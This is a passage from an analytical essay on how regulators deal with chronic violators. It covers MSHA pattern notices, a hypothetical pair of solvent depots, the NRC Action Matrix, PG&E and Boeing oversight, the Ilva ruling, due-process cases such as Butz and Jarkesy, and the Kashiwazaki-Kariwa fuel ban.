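Two other operators were under pattern notices at the time. MSHA had identified repeated caustic spills and leaks at Atalco's plant in Gramercy, Louisiana, and repeated roof and wall hazards at a Morton Salt mine in the same state. The department named no common hazard at Mine No. 39, which may have made a pattern there harder to demonstrate. But MSHA does not require violations to share a hazard, so the lack of one would not have been a reason to withhold the notice.

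### Corrective action programmes as mitigation

MSHA's list of mitigating circumstances includes a genuine change of owner, a mine becoming inactive, and a corrective action programme that is already reducing serious violations. The agency describes the last in much more detail than the other two. When a mine meets the criteria, the district manager reports any mitigating circumstances, a panel of officials reviews them within seven days, and a senior administrator makes the decision.

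MSHA must have approved the programme. The operator must have started it before the agency identified the mine, and must be meeting its milestones. The programme should set target rates for serious violations and dates for reaching them. MSHA also expects it to cover better or more frequent examinations, unannounced checks by managers, extra safety staff with authority to halt production, and training for miners on their right to report hazards. Unannounced checks would have been valuable at Mine No. 39, where weekly examinations had missed deep water and mud.

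If an operator started its programme in good time but MSHA has not yet been able to judge the results, the agency can in rare cases postpone the notice until it has inspected the whole mine. This would fit the sequence of events at Mine No. 39, although the department did not say that the mine had a programme.

The argument for giving credit is that a programme deals with the causes of violations, while a withdrawal order deals with one violation at a time. A programme can also start immediately, whereas an operator may fight a notice for years, as Brody Mining did. An operator that adopts a demanding programme before anyone forces it to also gives some evidence that it is willing to comply.

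Critics fear that programmes let repeat offenders escape punishment, and MSHA's early experience supports this concern. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found in 2010 that the plans that mines submitted after a warning ranged from a one-page memo to a document of more than 80 pages. MSHA did not approve or reject the plans, or check that operators had carried them out, so it could not show that the plans had contributed to any fall in violations.

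Submitting a plan gave an operator more time. MSHA had to finish inspecting the mine within 60 days of the warning, but if the operator submitted a plan, the agency had 90 days from the date of submission. An operator that took all 20 days it had to start a programme could therefore put off the deadline until 110 days after the warning. ProPublica's *Lack of Leadership by Mine Safety Regulators Put Miners at Risk* described the plans as a way to stall enforcement.

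Mitigation also protected mines that had relapsed. Thirteen mines' records deteriorated enough to justify a second warning, but MSHA sent one to only six, generally because of mitigating circumstances at the other seven. In two more cases, district managers recommended a full pattern notice, but an administrator decided against it, citing factors such as employee training and the operators' own safety audits. Training and audits may improve safety, but giving credit for them without a measured fall in violations rewards operators for trying, or sometimes only for appearing to try.

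The present requirements address much of this criticism, since MSHA now demands approval, milestones and results, but the targets remain a weakness. MSHA expects most effective programmes to aim either to halve the mine's rate of serious violations or to bring it down to the median for similar mines. Halving gives the worst mines the most lenient target. In MSHA's example, a mine that cuts its rate from 20 to 10 per 100 inspection hours has met its goal and may avoid a notice, even though the criterion is 8. A mine with a steady rate of 8.5 and no programme would have no such mitigation, even though its rate is lower.

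MSHA limits the harm from this leniency by warning that the first mine could still receive a notice at the next screening and should keep improving. It may also count an abandoned programme against the operator. MSHA could go further by giving credit for a halved rate only once and then requiring the median rate. If it also published each programme's targets and results whenever it withheld a notice, miners and other operators could see whether the leniency was justified.

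### Forty minor breaches against one critical failure

Suppose two solvent depots each have a permit with 400 conditions and are inspected four times a year. At Depot A, inspectors find 40 minor breaches over the year, such as a faded label or a late signature, each of a different condition and with its own cause. At Depot B, they find only one condition breached, but on every visit. Someone has switched off the device that stops the pump before a tank overflows. Staff switch it back on within the hour each time.

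The regulator should first consider the harm each breach could cause, even though Depot B has only 4 violations to Depot A's 40 and met 99.75 percent of its conditions to Depot A's 90 percent. None of Depot A's breaches could cause more than minimal harm, and they share no common cause, so the depot is in substantial compliance under the nursing-home definition. It should correct the breaches, and their number is a reason to ask how it keeps track of its duties, but not to threaten its permit.

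Depot B's breach could release a tank of flammable liquid. Inspectors found the device off on all four visits, which suggests that it is often off between inspections too. If it were off only a tenth of the time and inspectors arrived at random, the chance of this would be 1 in 10,000. Even if it were off half the time, the chance would be only 1 in 16, so half is a cautious estimate of how often it is off.

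Suppose a depot's staff start to overfill a tank twice a year, and the device that should stop the pump fails once in 100 times when switched on. With the device always on, the depot should expect 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 overflows a year, or one every fifty years. With the device off half the time, it should expect 2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01), or about one a year. Breaching one of 400 permit conditions has made overflows about fifty times as frequent.

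The absence of an overflow at Depot B is weak evidence of safety, because at a rate of one a year there is still a 36 percent chance of getting through any given year without one. The depot corrected each violation within the hour by switching the device back on, but this did not address why people kept switching it off. If false alarms were interrupting deliveries, for example, a more reliable sensor and a switch that staff cannot override would deserve credit once the depot's data showed that the device was staying on.

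A programme that only halved the problem, as MSHA's target allows, would not be enough, because the device would still be off a quarter of the time and the depot would still have an overflow about every two years on average. Halving may be a sensible first target for a mine with many different violations, but a critical safeguard has to work nearly all the time.

The assessment of Depot A would change if inspectors found that staff had signed for checks that nobody had done. Those breaches would no longer be minor, and the regulator would have to look again at the 360 conditions that the depot appeared to meet.

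## Choosing between restriction, suspension and revocation

Regulators usually have several options between a warning and revocation. At Depot B, for example, the regulator knows that staff keep switching off the device that prevents overflows. It could ban filling the affected tank until the company fits a switch that staff cannot override. This would end the danger just as closing the whole depot would, but would cost the company and its customers far less.

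| Response | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Closer inspection | The regulator does not yet know how bad the problem is | The operator already knows about the fault and leaves it |
| Agreed schedule | The operator is willing, but the repair takes time | The operator keeps asking for more time |
| Restriction | The danger grows with scale, speed or place | The operator ignores the limit, or already runs below it |
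| Partial closure | One unit is dangerous and can stop on its own | The other units need it to run safely |
| Suspension | A repair would remove the danger | Stopping is itself dangerous, or customers have no other supplier |
| Change of operator | The public needs the plant but cannot rely on its managers | No competent firm wants to take over |
| Revocation | Nothing else would make the operator safe | The owner abandons the site |

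If a regulator can restrict a plant's operations as well as close it, it should step in at a lower probability that the operator is incapable, and close the plant only at a higher one. Suppose the possible harm is 100, closure costs 10, and *p* is the chance that the operator is incapable. If the only alternative to closure is doing nothing, closure is justified once *p* passes 10 percent. A restriction that costs 2 and prevents 80 percent of the harm has an expected cost of 2 + 20*p*, compared with 100*p* for doing nothing and 10 for closure, so it has the lowest expected cost when *p* is between 2.5 and 40 percent.

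This depends on the operator respecting the limit. If the restriction prevents only 30 percent of the harm, it is the cheapest option only when *p* is between about 7 and 11 percent.

### A simple rule and its limits

A regulator could restrict a permit when it can isolate the hazard, suspend it when the operator can fix the fault, and revoke it when it doubts the operator's ability or honesty. This rule works well for Depot B, where the hazard is one tank. It also fits MSHA's withdrawal orders, which require miners to leave the affected part of a mine but let work continue elsewhere.

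The Delaware City refinery is a harder case. Its main fault is in one boiler, so the regulator could order the coker to stop whenever the boiler does. But DNREC has argued that shutting the refinery down for repairs could release more pollution. Limiting how much the coker may process during a boiler outage would avoid some of that risk. The company says it cut production voluntarily during the 2026 repair, and a permit condition could make such a cut compulsory and set its size.

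The revocation part of the rule is too harsh, because almost any chronic violator raises some doubt about its ability, and revocation is permanent. A suspension gives the operator a chance to remove the doubt, for example by replacing its maintenance managers and showing that repairs now last. Revocation makes more sense once the operator has had that chance and failed, or when the regulator has good evidence of deliberate deception.

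Deception also undermines the milder responses. A throughput limit works only if the throughput log is accurate, and a suspended operator that falsifies its repair records could restart with the fault still there. The regulator should therefore determine whether it can trust the operator's records before choosing between restriction and suspension.

The rule also treats ability as belonging to the company as a whole, when it may depend on a few managers. If the plant is sound and the public needs it, new management may solve the problem without a shutdown.

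### Reactors: the NRC's Action Matrix

The NRC uses a table called the Action Matrix to decide how closely to supervise each reactor. Pilgrim reached Column 4 of this table. The NRC colour-codes inspectors' findings and the performance figures that operators report every quarter by safety significance: Green for very low, White for low, Yellow for moderate and Red for high. NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) sets out the current version of the matrix.

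| Column | What puts a reactor there | The NRC's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green ratings, or White faults that the operator found itself | Routine inspection |
| 2 | Any other White ratings | An extra inspection of how the operator analysed the causes |
| 3 | One Yellow rating | A broader inspection, covering whether the plant's safety culture contributed |
| 4 | Two or more Yellow ratings, or one Red | The most extensive inspection and a letter recording the operator's commitments; the NRC may order a shutdown |
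| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the operator "can or will" protect the public | A shutdown order; the NRC may change, suspend or revoke the licence |

Columns 1 to 4 depend on ratings, but Column 5 depends on a judgement much like Delaware's test of inability or unwillingness. One example the NRC gives is a pattern of managers failing to stop earlier serious problems from recurring. The NRC expects a reactor to pass through Column 4 before Column 5, but does not require it.

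A reactor cannot leave a column just by waiting. Each finding counts until inspectors are satisfied with the operator's response, including during any appeal. A reactor in Column 4 stays there until it has met the commitments in the letter, even if no findings remain open. According to the manual, real improvement typically takes longer than several quarters, so the NRC can continue extra oversight for two years after a reactor leaves.

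In May 2026 the NRC stopped moving reactors to Column 3 of the matrix for White ratings alone, however many they had. Previously, three or more in one area of performance were enough. In *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025), NRC staff argued that each White rating signals a low-to-moderate risk and should prompt its own inspection, but that several together should not be treated as something worse. They noted that no reactor had reached Column 3 through accumulated White ratings since 2015. They also acknowledged that a declining plant might now stay in Column 2 for too long, and that inspectors would no longer carry out the broader inspection that independently examines safety culture. The commissioners approved the change in NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026).

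The old rule had not been triggered for years, but that is weak evidence for dropping it. A rule that seldom applies takes little effort to keep, and operators may have worked harder because two White ratings left them one short of Column 3. The old approach put Pilgrim in Column 4 for three White ratings, which would leave it in Column 2 under the present criteria unless a senior official approved a departure from the matrix.

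The staff's own paper also contains evidence that small problems add up. The NRC labels findings by underlying weakness, such as human error or a failure to find and fix problems. A review found that reactors with many findings of the same kind were at least twice as likely as others to drop out of Column 1 within a year, and nearly twice as likely to have an event that could have been a step towards an accident. The staff cited this as a reason to keep tracking those weaknesses, but it also counts against treating each White rating separately.

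The exemption for White faults that operators find themselves is easier to defend. It sets *D* at zero in the earlier comparison between disclosing and concealing a violation, so an operator loses nothing in the matrix by looking hard for faults. Inspectors must still check the repair. The staff estimated that about a fifth of White findings over ten years would have qualified. But because the matrix doesn't limit the exemption to a first occurrence, a plant that finds the same kind of fault every year would stay in Column 1.

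The NRC is also inspecting less. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) puts the cut in routine inspection hours at 38 percent, including changes made in 2025 and security changes that are still proposed. A reactor can therefore stay in Column 1 partly because inspectors looked less. Of the 84 findings rated above Green from 2015 to 2024, 65 percent came to light because the fault became apparent on its own or through follow-up work such as reviewing the operator's event reports. The other 35 percent came from inspections of security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety, where problems are most likely to go unnoticed when inspectors spend less time on site.

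Few reactors are near the columns that call for the strongest regulatory action. For 2025, 90 of the 95 reactors were in the top performance category and five were in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

### PG&E: replacing the managers before the company

Shutting down is a credible threat against one reactor, but hardly against Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which has about 99,000 miles of power lines in California. The company went bankrupt in 2019 after several catastrophic wildfires. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) let it emerge in 2020 on condition that it accept a six-step process, which CPUC's *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement Process* sets out:

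1. PG&E submits a plan to correct the problem within 20 days, and CPUC staff monitor its progress.
2. Staff inspect more often and may audit safety spending, and PG&E's chief risk officer reports to the commission every quarter.
3. An independent monitor oversees the plan and must certify it.
4. PG&E hires a chief restructuring officer from a list that an outside party draws up. This officer has full management responsibility for the plan.
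5. The CPUC asks a court to appoint a receiver, who would run the business but could not sell it.
6. The CPUC issues a show-cause order or opens an investigation, and may put conditions on PG&E's operating certificate or revoke it.

PG&E normally moves one step at a time, but some events can lead directly to a higher step. If a fire destroys 1,000 or more homes or commercial buildings and appears to result from PG&E's failure to follow the rules, the CPUC can place the company in Step 2. If the CPUC formally finds that such a fire resulted from wilful misconduct or repeated and serious violations, it can place the company in Step 4.

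Revocation is unlikely because the CPUC can start Step 6 only if a receiver has spent at least nine months in charge and concluded that it cannot restore safe service, if 18 months of Step 5 have not solved the problem, or if the CPUC cannot obtain a receiver. Steps 4 and 5 are more believable threats because they change who runs the company while the lines stay in service, so the CPUC could carry them out without finding another company to serve PG&E's customers.

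PG&E entered Step 1 in April 2021 because it had not focused its tree-clearing where wildfire risk was greatest. According to CPUC's *Resolution M-4864* (2022), less than 5 percent of PG&E's enhanced clearing in 2020 was on its 20 highest-risk lines. PG&E explained that it was still finishing work from 2019, that its ranking gave wildfire no more weight than four other factors, including capacity and reliability, and that its target was to do half the work on the riskiest half of its circuits. That target was almost meaningless, because crews picking circuits at random would meet it on average.

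In 2021 PG&E did 98 percent of its clearing work in the riskiest 20 percent of line segments, against a target of more than 80 percent, and cleared 1,983 miles against a goal of 1,800. In the first half of 2022 the share in the riskiest segments rose to 99.9 percent. CPUC staff checked the company's account through 12 data requests, interviews and a field visit. The commission released PG&E from the process on 1 December 2022, about 20 months after it entered, according to CPUC's *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement of PG&E*. In August 2021 the CPUC's president had begun looking into whether PG&E should move to a higher step, but it never did.

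PG&E met the exit conditions by cutting the right trees, and did not have to show that the risk of fire had fallen. Commission staff noted that the company had not compared its risk model's results before and after the work. Fires themselves would be a poor test because large ones are rare and depend heavily on the weather, so a quiet year would prove little. But the before-and-after comparison would have cost little, and would have shown whether the spending was reducing risk according to PG&E's own model.

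### Boeing: a limit on growth

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 MAX in flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, treated aircraft already flying separately from those still to be built. The day after the blowout, it grounded 171 aircraft until airlines had inspected them, which it expected to take four to eight hours per aircraft. This was a suspension in its simplest form, because inspection and repair could remove the hazard.

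The FAA chose a restriction for new aircraft. It announced that month that it was capping 737 MAX production at 38 a month and would not agree to any expansion until satisfied that Boeing had resolved its quality problems. A six-week audit then found breaches in how Boeing controlled its manufacturing process, stored and handled parts, and checked its products, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). The FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan, received it in May and began weekly meetings with the company to review progress.

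For much of the first year the cap had no direct effect, because Boeing was building far fewer than 38 aircraft a month. Yamat and Funk (2025), in *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*, attribute the low output to investigations and a strike that idled factories for almost eight weeks. Boeing reached the limit only in the second quarter of 2025. The cap still mattered because Boeing needed the FAA's approval to exceed it. Boeing had built more than 50 MAX aircraft a month before the two fatal crashes of 2018 and 2019, and had more than 6,200 airliners on order by April 2026, so it had buyers for any extra aircraft. By comparison, the $3.1 million in fines that the FAA sought for violations between September 2023 and February 2024 is a small fraction of the price of one airliner.

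The FAA relaxed its controls in stages:

- In September 2025, FAA (2025) let Boeing resume issuing safety certificates for some new MAX aircraft, on alternate weeks with the agency. The FAA had kept that job to itself since 2019.
- In October 2025 it allowed 42 aircraft a month.
- In May 2026 it supported a rise to 47 after another review of the production lines.

Reports differ on whether a formal cap still exists. Yamat and Funk say the October decision raised the limit, while AviationPros reported that the FAA had removed it. Boeing's next goal is 52 a month in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*.

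The strongest objection to the cap is that it did not target the defect, since a worker can also forget to refit a bolt on a slow production line. But speed does seem to matter at Boeing. Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said in May 2026 that the Renton factory could not reach 57 aircraft a month "with our current safety and quality processes". A cap with staged increases also lets the regulator see how the factory performs at one rate before allowing the next. Driverless fleets suit the same approach, because a regulator can limit the number of cars or the area they serve.

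### What closure costs

Suspending or revoking a permit deprives workers of income and customers of supplies, though neither group broke the rules. The Tennessee Valley reactor shutdowns also harmed people who lived near the coal plants that replaced the reactors. Legislators can shift some of the cost to the operator. US mining law, for instance, entitles miners to up to a week's pay from the operator when inspectors close a mine because of its violations. Workers still lose income if the closure lasts longer.

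Some hazards continue after operation stops. A reactor's fuel gives off about 6 percent of its full-power heat just after shutdown and, a day later, roughly half a percent, so it needs cooling, power and trained staff long after the reactor has stopped earning money. An underground mine fills with water, and often methane, when nobody runs the pumps and fans. A regulator that closes such a site has to make sure someone is still paid to look after it.

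The duty to clean up also survives suspension or revocation. Under the surface coal mining rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, an operator whose permit is suspended must stop mining and correct every violation listed in the order. If the permit is revoked, it must still finish restoring the land by a set date. But revocation takes away the income that would pay for the work. Delaware faced this problem with Mike Davidson Enterprises, the recycling firm whose waste stayed behind after the state revoked its permit. Regulators can reduce this risk by requiring a bond or insurance before they grant the permit, when the operator still has a reason to pay.

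These costs tempt governments to keep extending deadlines. The Ilva steelworks in Taranto, southern Italy, is one of the largest in Europe, and people living nearby have long blamed it for illness. Italian judges ordered the seizure of its most polluting units in 2012. The government passed special laws to keep it running, citing jobs and its importance to the economy, and repeatedly extended its deadlines for environmental improvements. Residents sued in Milan, and the court referred questions to the EU Court of Justice.

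In *Ilva and Others* (C-626/22), decided in June 2024, the EU court ruled that authorities must assess a plant's effects on human health when they grant or review its permit. They must consider all the harmful substances it is known to emit, including any that the original permit ignored. If the plant poses serious and significant dangers to health or the environment, they cannot keep extending its compliance deadlines and must suspend operation. The court left the Milan judges to decide whether Ilva posed such dangers.

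The ruling avoids the gap in Minnesota's main pollution rule, which lets an operator agree to every schedule without meeting any of them. It also limits how much weight a government can give to the cost of closure. In the earlier inequality, *C* may be enormous at Taranto, but the authorities can no longer weigh it against *M* once *M* includes serious danger to health. The argument for this limit is that jobs and steel output are easy to count and have powerful defenders, while illness appears slowly and is hard to trace to one plant. The argument against it is that a sudden closure can also damage health, through unemployment and poverty, and the ruling gives a government little room to take this into account.

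The US Environmental Protection Agency moved in the opposite direction in March 2025. Its acting head of enforcement told staff in a memo that enforcement should not shut down any stage of energy production or power generation unless there was an imminent and substantial threat to human health or a law or rule expressly required a shutdown. The memo also required senior approval for orders that would significantly disrupt energy production. It instructs only the agency's own staff, so it does not change the law or bind state agencies such as DNREC, and the agency could withdraw it without a rule-making.

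Supporters can point out that power cuts endanger people, that dirtier plants may replace the one that closes, and that a regional office should not make a decision with such wide effects. Requiring senior approval is enough to address the last concern. The near-ban on shutdowns goes much further, because it applies the same test to a small oil facility that nobody needs as to a large power station that a region depends on.

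The exceptions also fit chronic violators poorly. A plant that exceeds its limits every month may shorten lives without posing an imminent threat in the legal sense. The memo weakens the threat of suspension against such a plant, and fines may not be a strong enough deterrent to make up for this, since an energy company can earn more in a day than the maximum penalty. A narrower instruction would have told staff to compare the harm from closure with the harm from continued operation in each case, and to consider a restriction or partial closure first.

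## Notice, hearing and return to operation

Before a regulator can suspend or revoke a permit, it normally has to tell the operator why and give it a chance to answer. In the US, section 558(c) of the *Administrative Procedure Act* requires federal agencies to give a licence holder written notice of the facts or conduct at issue, and an opportunity to "demonstrate or achieve compliance with all lawful requirements", before starting proceedings to withdraw the licence. An operator can therefore keep its licence by showing that it never broke the rule or by correcting the violation.

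A second chance to comply before losing a permit is fair to an ordinary operator, but it works poorly with a chronic violator, which may comply each time it is asked and then violate again. At the imaginary Depot B, staff switched the overflow device back on within an hour after each inspection. If that counted as compliance, the depot could repeat the violation indefinitely without losing its permit.

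The words "all lawful requirements" help a little, because correcting only the fault the inspector wrote down is not enough. The section also lets an agency withhold the second chance in cases of wilfulness, or where "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise".

### When a repeated violation becomes wilful

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Butz v. Glover Livestock Commission Co.* (1973) concerned a stockyard in Pine Bluff, Arkansas, that sold livestock for farmers on commission. Federal investigators found in 1964, 1966 and 1967 that it had recorded some animals as lighter than they were and underpaid the farmers, and the Department of Agriculture warned it informally. When investigators found more false weights in 1969, the department began proceedings and suspended the stockyard's registration for 20 days.

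The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit held that the department had satisfied section 558 because the stockyard had shown "careless disregard" of the law, which the court treated as wilful. The Supreme Court reviewed only the severity of the sanction, so it did not settle what wilfulness means under section 558, though it remarked in a footnote that the word could cover careless or negligent conduct. But the appeals courts for the Fourth and Tenth Circuits require an intentional misdeed, or neglect of a known duty so gross that it amounts to one.

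Under either standard, earlier warnings help the agency. A written warning can serve as the notice that section 558 requires, and an operator that ignores it will struggle to claim it did not know its duty. The two standards matter most for an operator that takes a warning seriously and fails anyway. A company that investigates a fault, reaches the wrong conclusion and has the same fault again has probably not been grossly negligent and may not even have been careless. It should get its second chance unless waiting would be dangerous.

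If agencies read the safety exception loosely, it could apply to almost every case, since nearly every rule for a mine or a reactor concerns safety. It is more sensible to apply it only when the delay itself would be dangerous. Suppose a hearing takes two months. At Depot B, where the device is off half the time and the tank overflows about once a year, the chance of an overflow during those two months is about 15 percent. With the device always on, it would be about 0.3 percent. The delay is therefore tolerable at a depot that keeps its device on, but reckless at Depot B unless the regulator first bans filling the tank.

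### The show-cause order and the burden of proof

In surface coal mining, the formal process starts with a show-cause order. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the federal agency's director sends a copy to the Office of Hearings and Appeals and to any state regulator. If the operator answers and asks for a hearing, the office must hold a public one and give 30 days' written notice. The director also advertises the hearing in a local newspaper where practicable. The office must issue a written decision within 60 days of the hearing.

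Publishing the date matters because neighbours and workers may know things that neither side intends to mention. The time limits are less reassuring than they look because they cover the notice and the decision but not the months of preparation in between. The RWR case still took about eight months.

In Delaware the regulator, DNREC, bears the burden of proof, although the name "show-cause order" suggests that the operator must prove its innocence. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, DNREC's complaint to the Environmental Appeals Board must set out the facts, the law and every restriction and fine it wants. DNREC must then prove that, more likely than not, the operator is a chronic violator and the sanctions are justified.

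Making the regulator justify the sanction as well as the label is a good rule, because a record can prove chronic non-compliance without showing that closure would help. But the standard of proof is a poor fit for very dangerous sites, where a 10 percent chance that the operator is incapable can justify closure. The Board can't apply the label unless that chance is above 50 percent. To close a site when the chance is between those figures, DNREC would need a ground based on danger or doubt, not proof of incapacity.

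The Delaware statute lets the Secretary reject an application or revoke a permit after finding that the applicant has run a facility in a way that casts "substantial doubt" on its ability or willingness to protect the public. The Secretary may also act on a pattern of ongoing violations that presents "a serious, imminent threat to public health". Neither ground mentions a prior decision by the Board. The "substantial doubt" wording refers to a facility "for which a permit is being requested", so it fits new applications and renewals better than a permit already in force, and an operator facing revocation on that ground would surely argue this.

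### Closing first and hearing the operator later

When the danger is immediate, the regulator may suspend the permit and hold the hearing afterwards. Delaware requires its environmental regulator, DNREC, to provide expedited hearings and appeals for permits that its Secretary revokes. The US law on licensed agricultural warehouses, quoted in OpenJurist's *7 USC 252*, distinguishes temporary suspension more clearly. The Secretary of Agriculture can suspend or revoke a licence for a material violation after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and can separately suspend one temporarily.

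Emergency suspension suits sudden dangers better than chronic ones. An operator can ask why a fault that inspectors have known about for three years became an emergency this week. Commissioner Althen raised a similar objection in the Brody Mining case. A regulator has a good answer if something has changed, for example if a backup has been lost or inspectors have discovered that inspection records were false. If nothing has changed, it should use the ordinary procedure and ask for an early hearing date.

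A hearing that comes very late is worth little, because a suspended company may run out of money before it can prove the regulator wrong. Brody was still waiting for its hearing two years after its notice. One remedy is for the emergency order to lapse if the regulator has not started the hearing within a fixed number of days. Delay would then hurt the regulator as well as the operator.

### How closely courts examine the sanction

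An operator that loses on the facts may still argue that the punishment is too harsh. Glover Livestock at first succeeded with this argument. The hearing examiner had recommended a 30-day suspension, which the department's deciding official cut to 20 days. The appeals court upheld the findings and the order to stop the false weighing but called the suspension "unconscionable". It thought the department normally reserved suspensions for "intentional and flagrant" violations, and that the order and the bad publicity would be enough.

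The U.S. Supreme Court restored the suspension by seven votes to two. Congress had allowed the department to suspend any registered dealer that broke the law, whether deliberately or through negligence, and the statute did not require equal sanctions for similar violations. A court could overturn the department's choice of sanction only if it was "unwarranted in law" or "without justification in fact", and the stockyard's disregard of earlier warnings was enough justification. The majority also doubted the appeals court's account of past practice, because it found seven earlier suspensions for false weighing without any finding that the conduct was intentional or flagrant.

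Justice Stewart, dissenting, argued that the appeals court had only applied the principle of treating like cases alike. He warned that the ruling moved agency decisions "one step closer to unreviewability". This worry is serious for permits because, where the law allows revocation for any breach, *Butz* leaves an operator little room to complain that a rival with a worse record kept its permit.

*Butz* is easier to defend for chronic violators than for first offenders. If courts required uniform sanctions, a regulator that had been lenient for years could never become stricter, because each lenient decision would protect the next operator. Glover's suspension lasted 20 days and followed several warnings, so the case gives less support to an agency that permanently revokes a permit without warning.

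### What *Jarkesy* changed

Since the Supreme Court decided *Butz*, fines have become harder for at least some federal agencies to impose. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court held that the Seventh Amendment, which preserves the right to a jury in many civil cases, did not allow the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, to impose fines for securities fraud through its in-house judges. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the most important factor was that a fine is meant to punish, which is traditionally the work of a court with a jury. The offence also closely resembled common-law fraud.

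The Court limited the effect of that ruling on 4 June 2026. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined mobile phone companies over their handling of customers' location data, including $57 million for AT&T. The Court upheld the procedure by eight votes to one because the FCC cannot collect such a fine itself. If a company refuses to pay, the Justice Department has to sue within five years and prove the case from scratch, before a jury if the company wants one.

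Neither ruling concerned a permit, and the reasoning in *Jarkesy* gives regulators good reason to think that most suspensions would survive a similar challenge. An order that keeps a plant shut until the operator repairs it prevents harm, whereas a fine punishes past conduct. A fixed suspension like Glover's looks more like punishment, since the stockyard had nothing to repair before reopening on day 21. An operator might be able to challenge a suspension on that ground, though it is still not a demand for money.

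Courts have not settled how far *Jarkesy* extends. Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit*, by a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief supporting the FCC, reports that companies have used *Jarkesy* to challenge agency decisions that involved no fine. One court threw out proceedings that had ended in an order to stop deceptive advertising. In 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards*, about in-house decisions on violations of a farm-worker visa programme. That case could clarify which matters agencies may decide without a jury under the "public rights" exception. The categories the Court has recognised include public lands, public benefits and immigration, but not operating permits as such.

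The FCC ruling could also affect the compliance record. The Court treated the FCC's fines as non-binding partly because the law forbids the agency to hold an unresolved fine against a company in any other FCC proceeding. An agency that copied this model might therefore have to leave contested fines out of a test of chronic non-compliance until a court ruled on them. Because the government would have up to five years to sue, many fines would fall outside the look-back period before a ruling. The agency could instead try to prove the underlying violations in the permit hearing, which would take more work but give the operator a proper chance to answer them.

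*Jarkesy* disrupts state regulators less because the Seventh Amendment does not bind the states. For example, the ruling does not govern DNREC's $960,000 fine on the Delaware City refinery.

### Deciding when a suspension ends

An order that suspends a permit should state the conditions for lifting it. Otherwise the operator cannot plan its repairs, and the regulator can keep adding demands or drop them under pressure to let the plant reopen.

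Delaware's chronic violator regulation of 2004, reproduced in DNREC's order repealing it, was unusually detailed on this. The notice that applied the label had to state what the operator must do to have it removed. Once the operator had done so, it could petition the Secretary. The petition had to describe:

- how the operator had met the conditions, confirmed by an independent audit if the Secretary required one;
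- what it had done to prevent similar violations;
- any violations since the notice, and how it had dealt with them.

DNREC then published the petition and invited comments for 90 days. It had 30 days to check that the petition was complete, 90 more for inspections, and another 60 to decide, about six months in all. A resident with a good reason could ask for a public meeting.

The requirement to list later violations was the best part of the procedure, because it made relapses part of the decision without making one minor violation disqualifying. The audit provisions were weaker because audits were optional and the regulation did not specify who would choose or pay the auditor, so an operator could have hired a friendly one. DNREC repealed the regulation, including these steps, in 2014. The current statute allows DNREC to write new rules on lifting the label but does not require it to.

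Under the rules of the US Mine Safety and Health Administration, a pattern-of-violations notice ends when 90 days pass without a withdrawal order, or when an inspection of the whole mine finds no serious violations. The operator does not have to file a petition or hire an auditor, and nobody has to judge whether its managers have changed.

Going 90 days without a serious violation is a severe test for a large mine. An average underground coal mine inspected as heavily as Mine No. 39 would have about 28 serious violations a year, or about seven in 90 days. If violations turned up at random, its chance of going 90 days without one would be about one in a thousand. To have an even chance, it would have to cut its violations to fewer than three a year. Inspectors tend to find violations in clusters, so the real odds are better, but a mine as good as its peers can still fail to get the notice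 lifted.

The same test may be too easy for a small surface mine. MSHA is required to inspect surface mines only twice a year, so 90 days could pass without an inspection unless it adds more. Measuring the period in inspection hours would treat both mines more fairly. For example, a regulator could require 200 hours of inspection with a rate of serious violations no higher than the median for similar mines.

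Neither approach directly tests whether an operator can find and correct its own faults. Japan's nuclear regulator tried to do that at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa.

### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa: a ban lifted after 27 checks

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owns Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, on Japan's west coast, the world's largest nuclear power station by capacity. TEPCO also ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where three reactors melted down in 2011. According to 原子力規制庁's *柏崎刈羽原子力発電所の核物質防護に係る追加検査及び東京電力に対する原子炉設置者としての適格性判断の再確認（概略版）* (2024), a summary by the regulator's staff, an employee used a colleague's ID card to enter the control room in September 2020. In January 2021 it emerged that some security equipment had been broken for about 11 months, without adequate monitoring in its place.

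World Nuclear News' *NRA lifts ban on Kashiwazaki-Kariwa fuel activities* reports that the regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, rated the equipment failures "red", the worst of its four grades. The regulator moved the plant from Category 1 to Category 4 of an oversight scale much like the American one on 23 March 2021. On 14 April it banned TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel there until the plant returned to Category 1. No reactor at the site was running, but the ban prevented TEPCO from loading fuel and restarting Units 6 and 7. Restarting them would have added an estimated ¥100 billion a year to TEPCO's earnings.

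TEPCO knew from the start that the ban would end when it returned to Category 1, which required showing that it could correct its own failings without the regulator's help. It did not know the detailed checks, because the regulator wrote them during the inspection.

原子力規制庁's *東京電力ホールディングス株式会社柏崎刈羽原子力発電所に対する追加検査の結果の報告* (2023), the final inspection report, describes three phases. Inspectors first looked for causes and found that senior managers had taken too little interest in security, staff did not understand it well, the system for correcting faults was not working, and contractors were reluctant to challenge TEPCO. They next made 27 checks of the company's improvements and by May 2023 were satisfied on 23. The four open points concerned surveillance in bad weather, the handling of fault reports, the approval of changes to security, and whether the improvements would last. The Authority broke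 these into 14 further checks.

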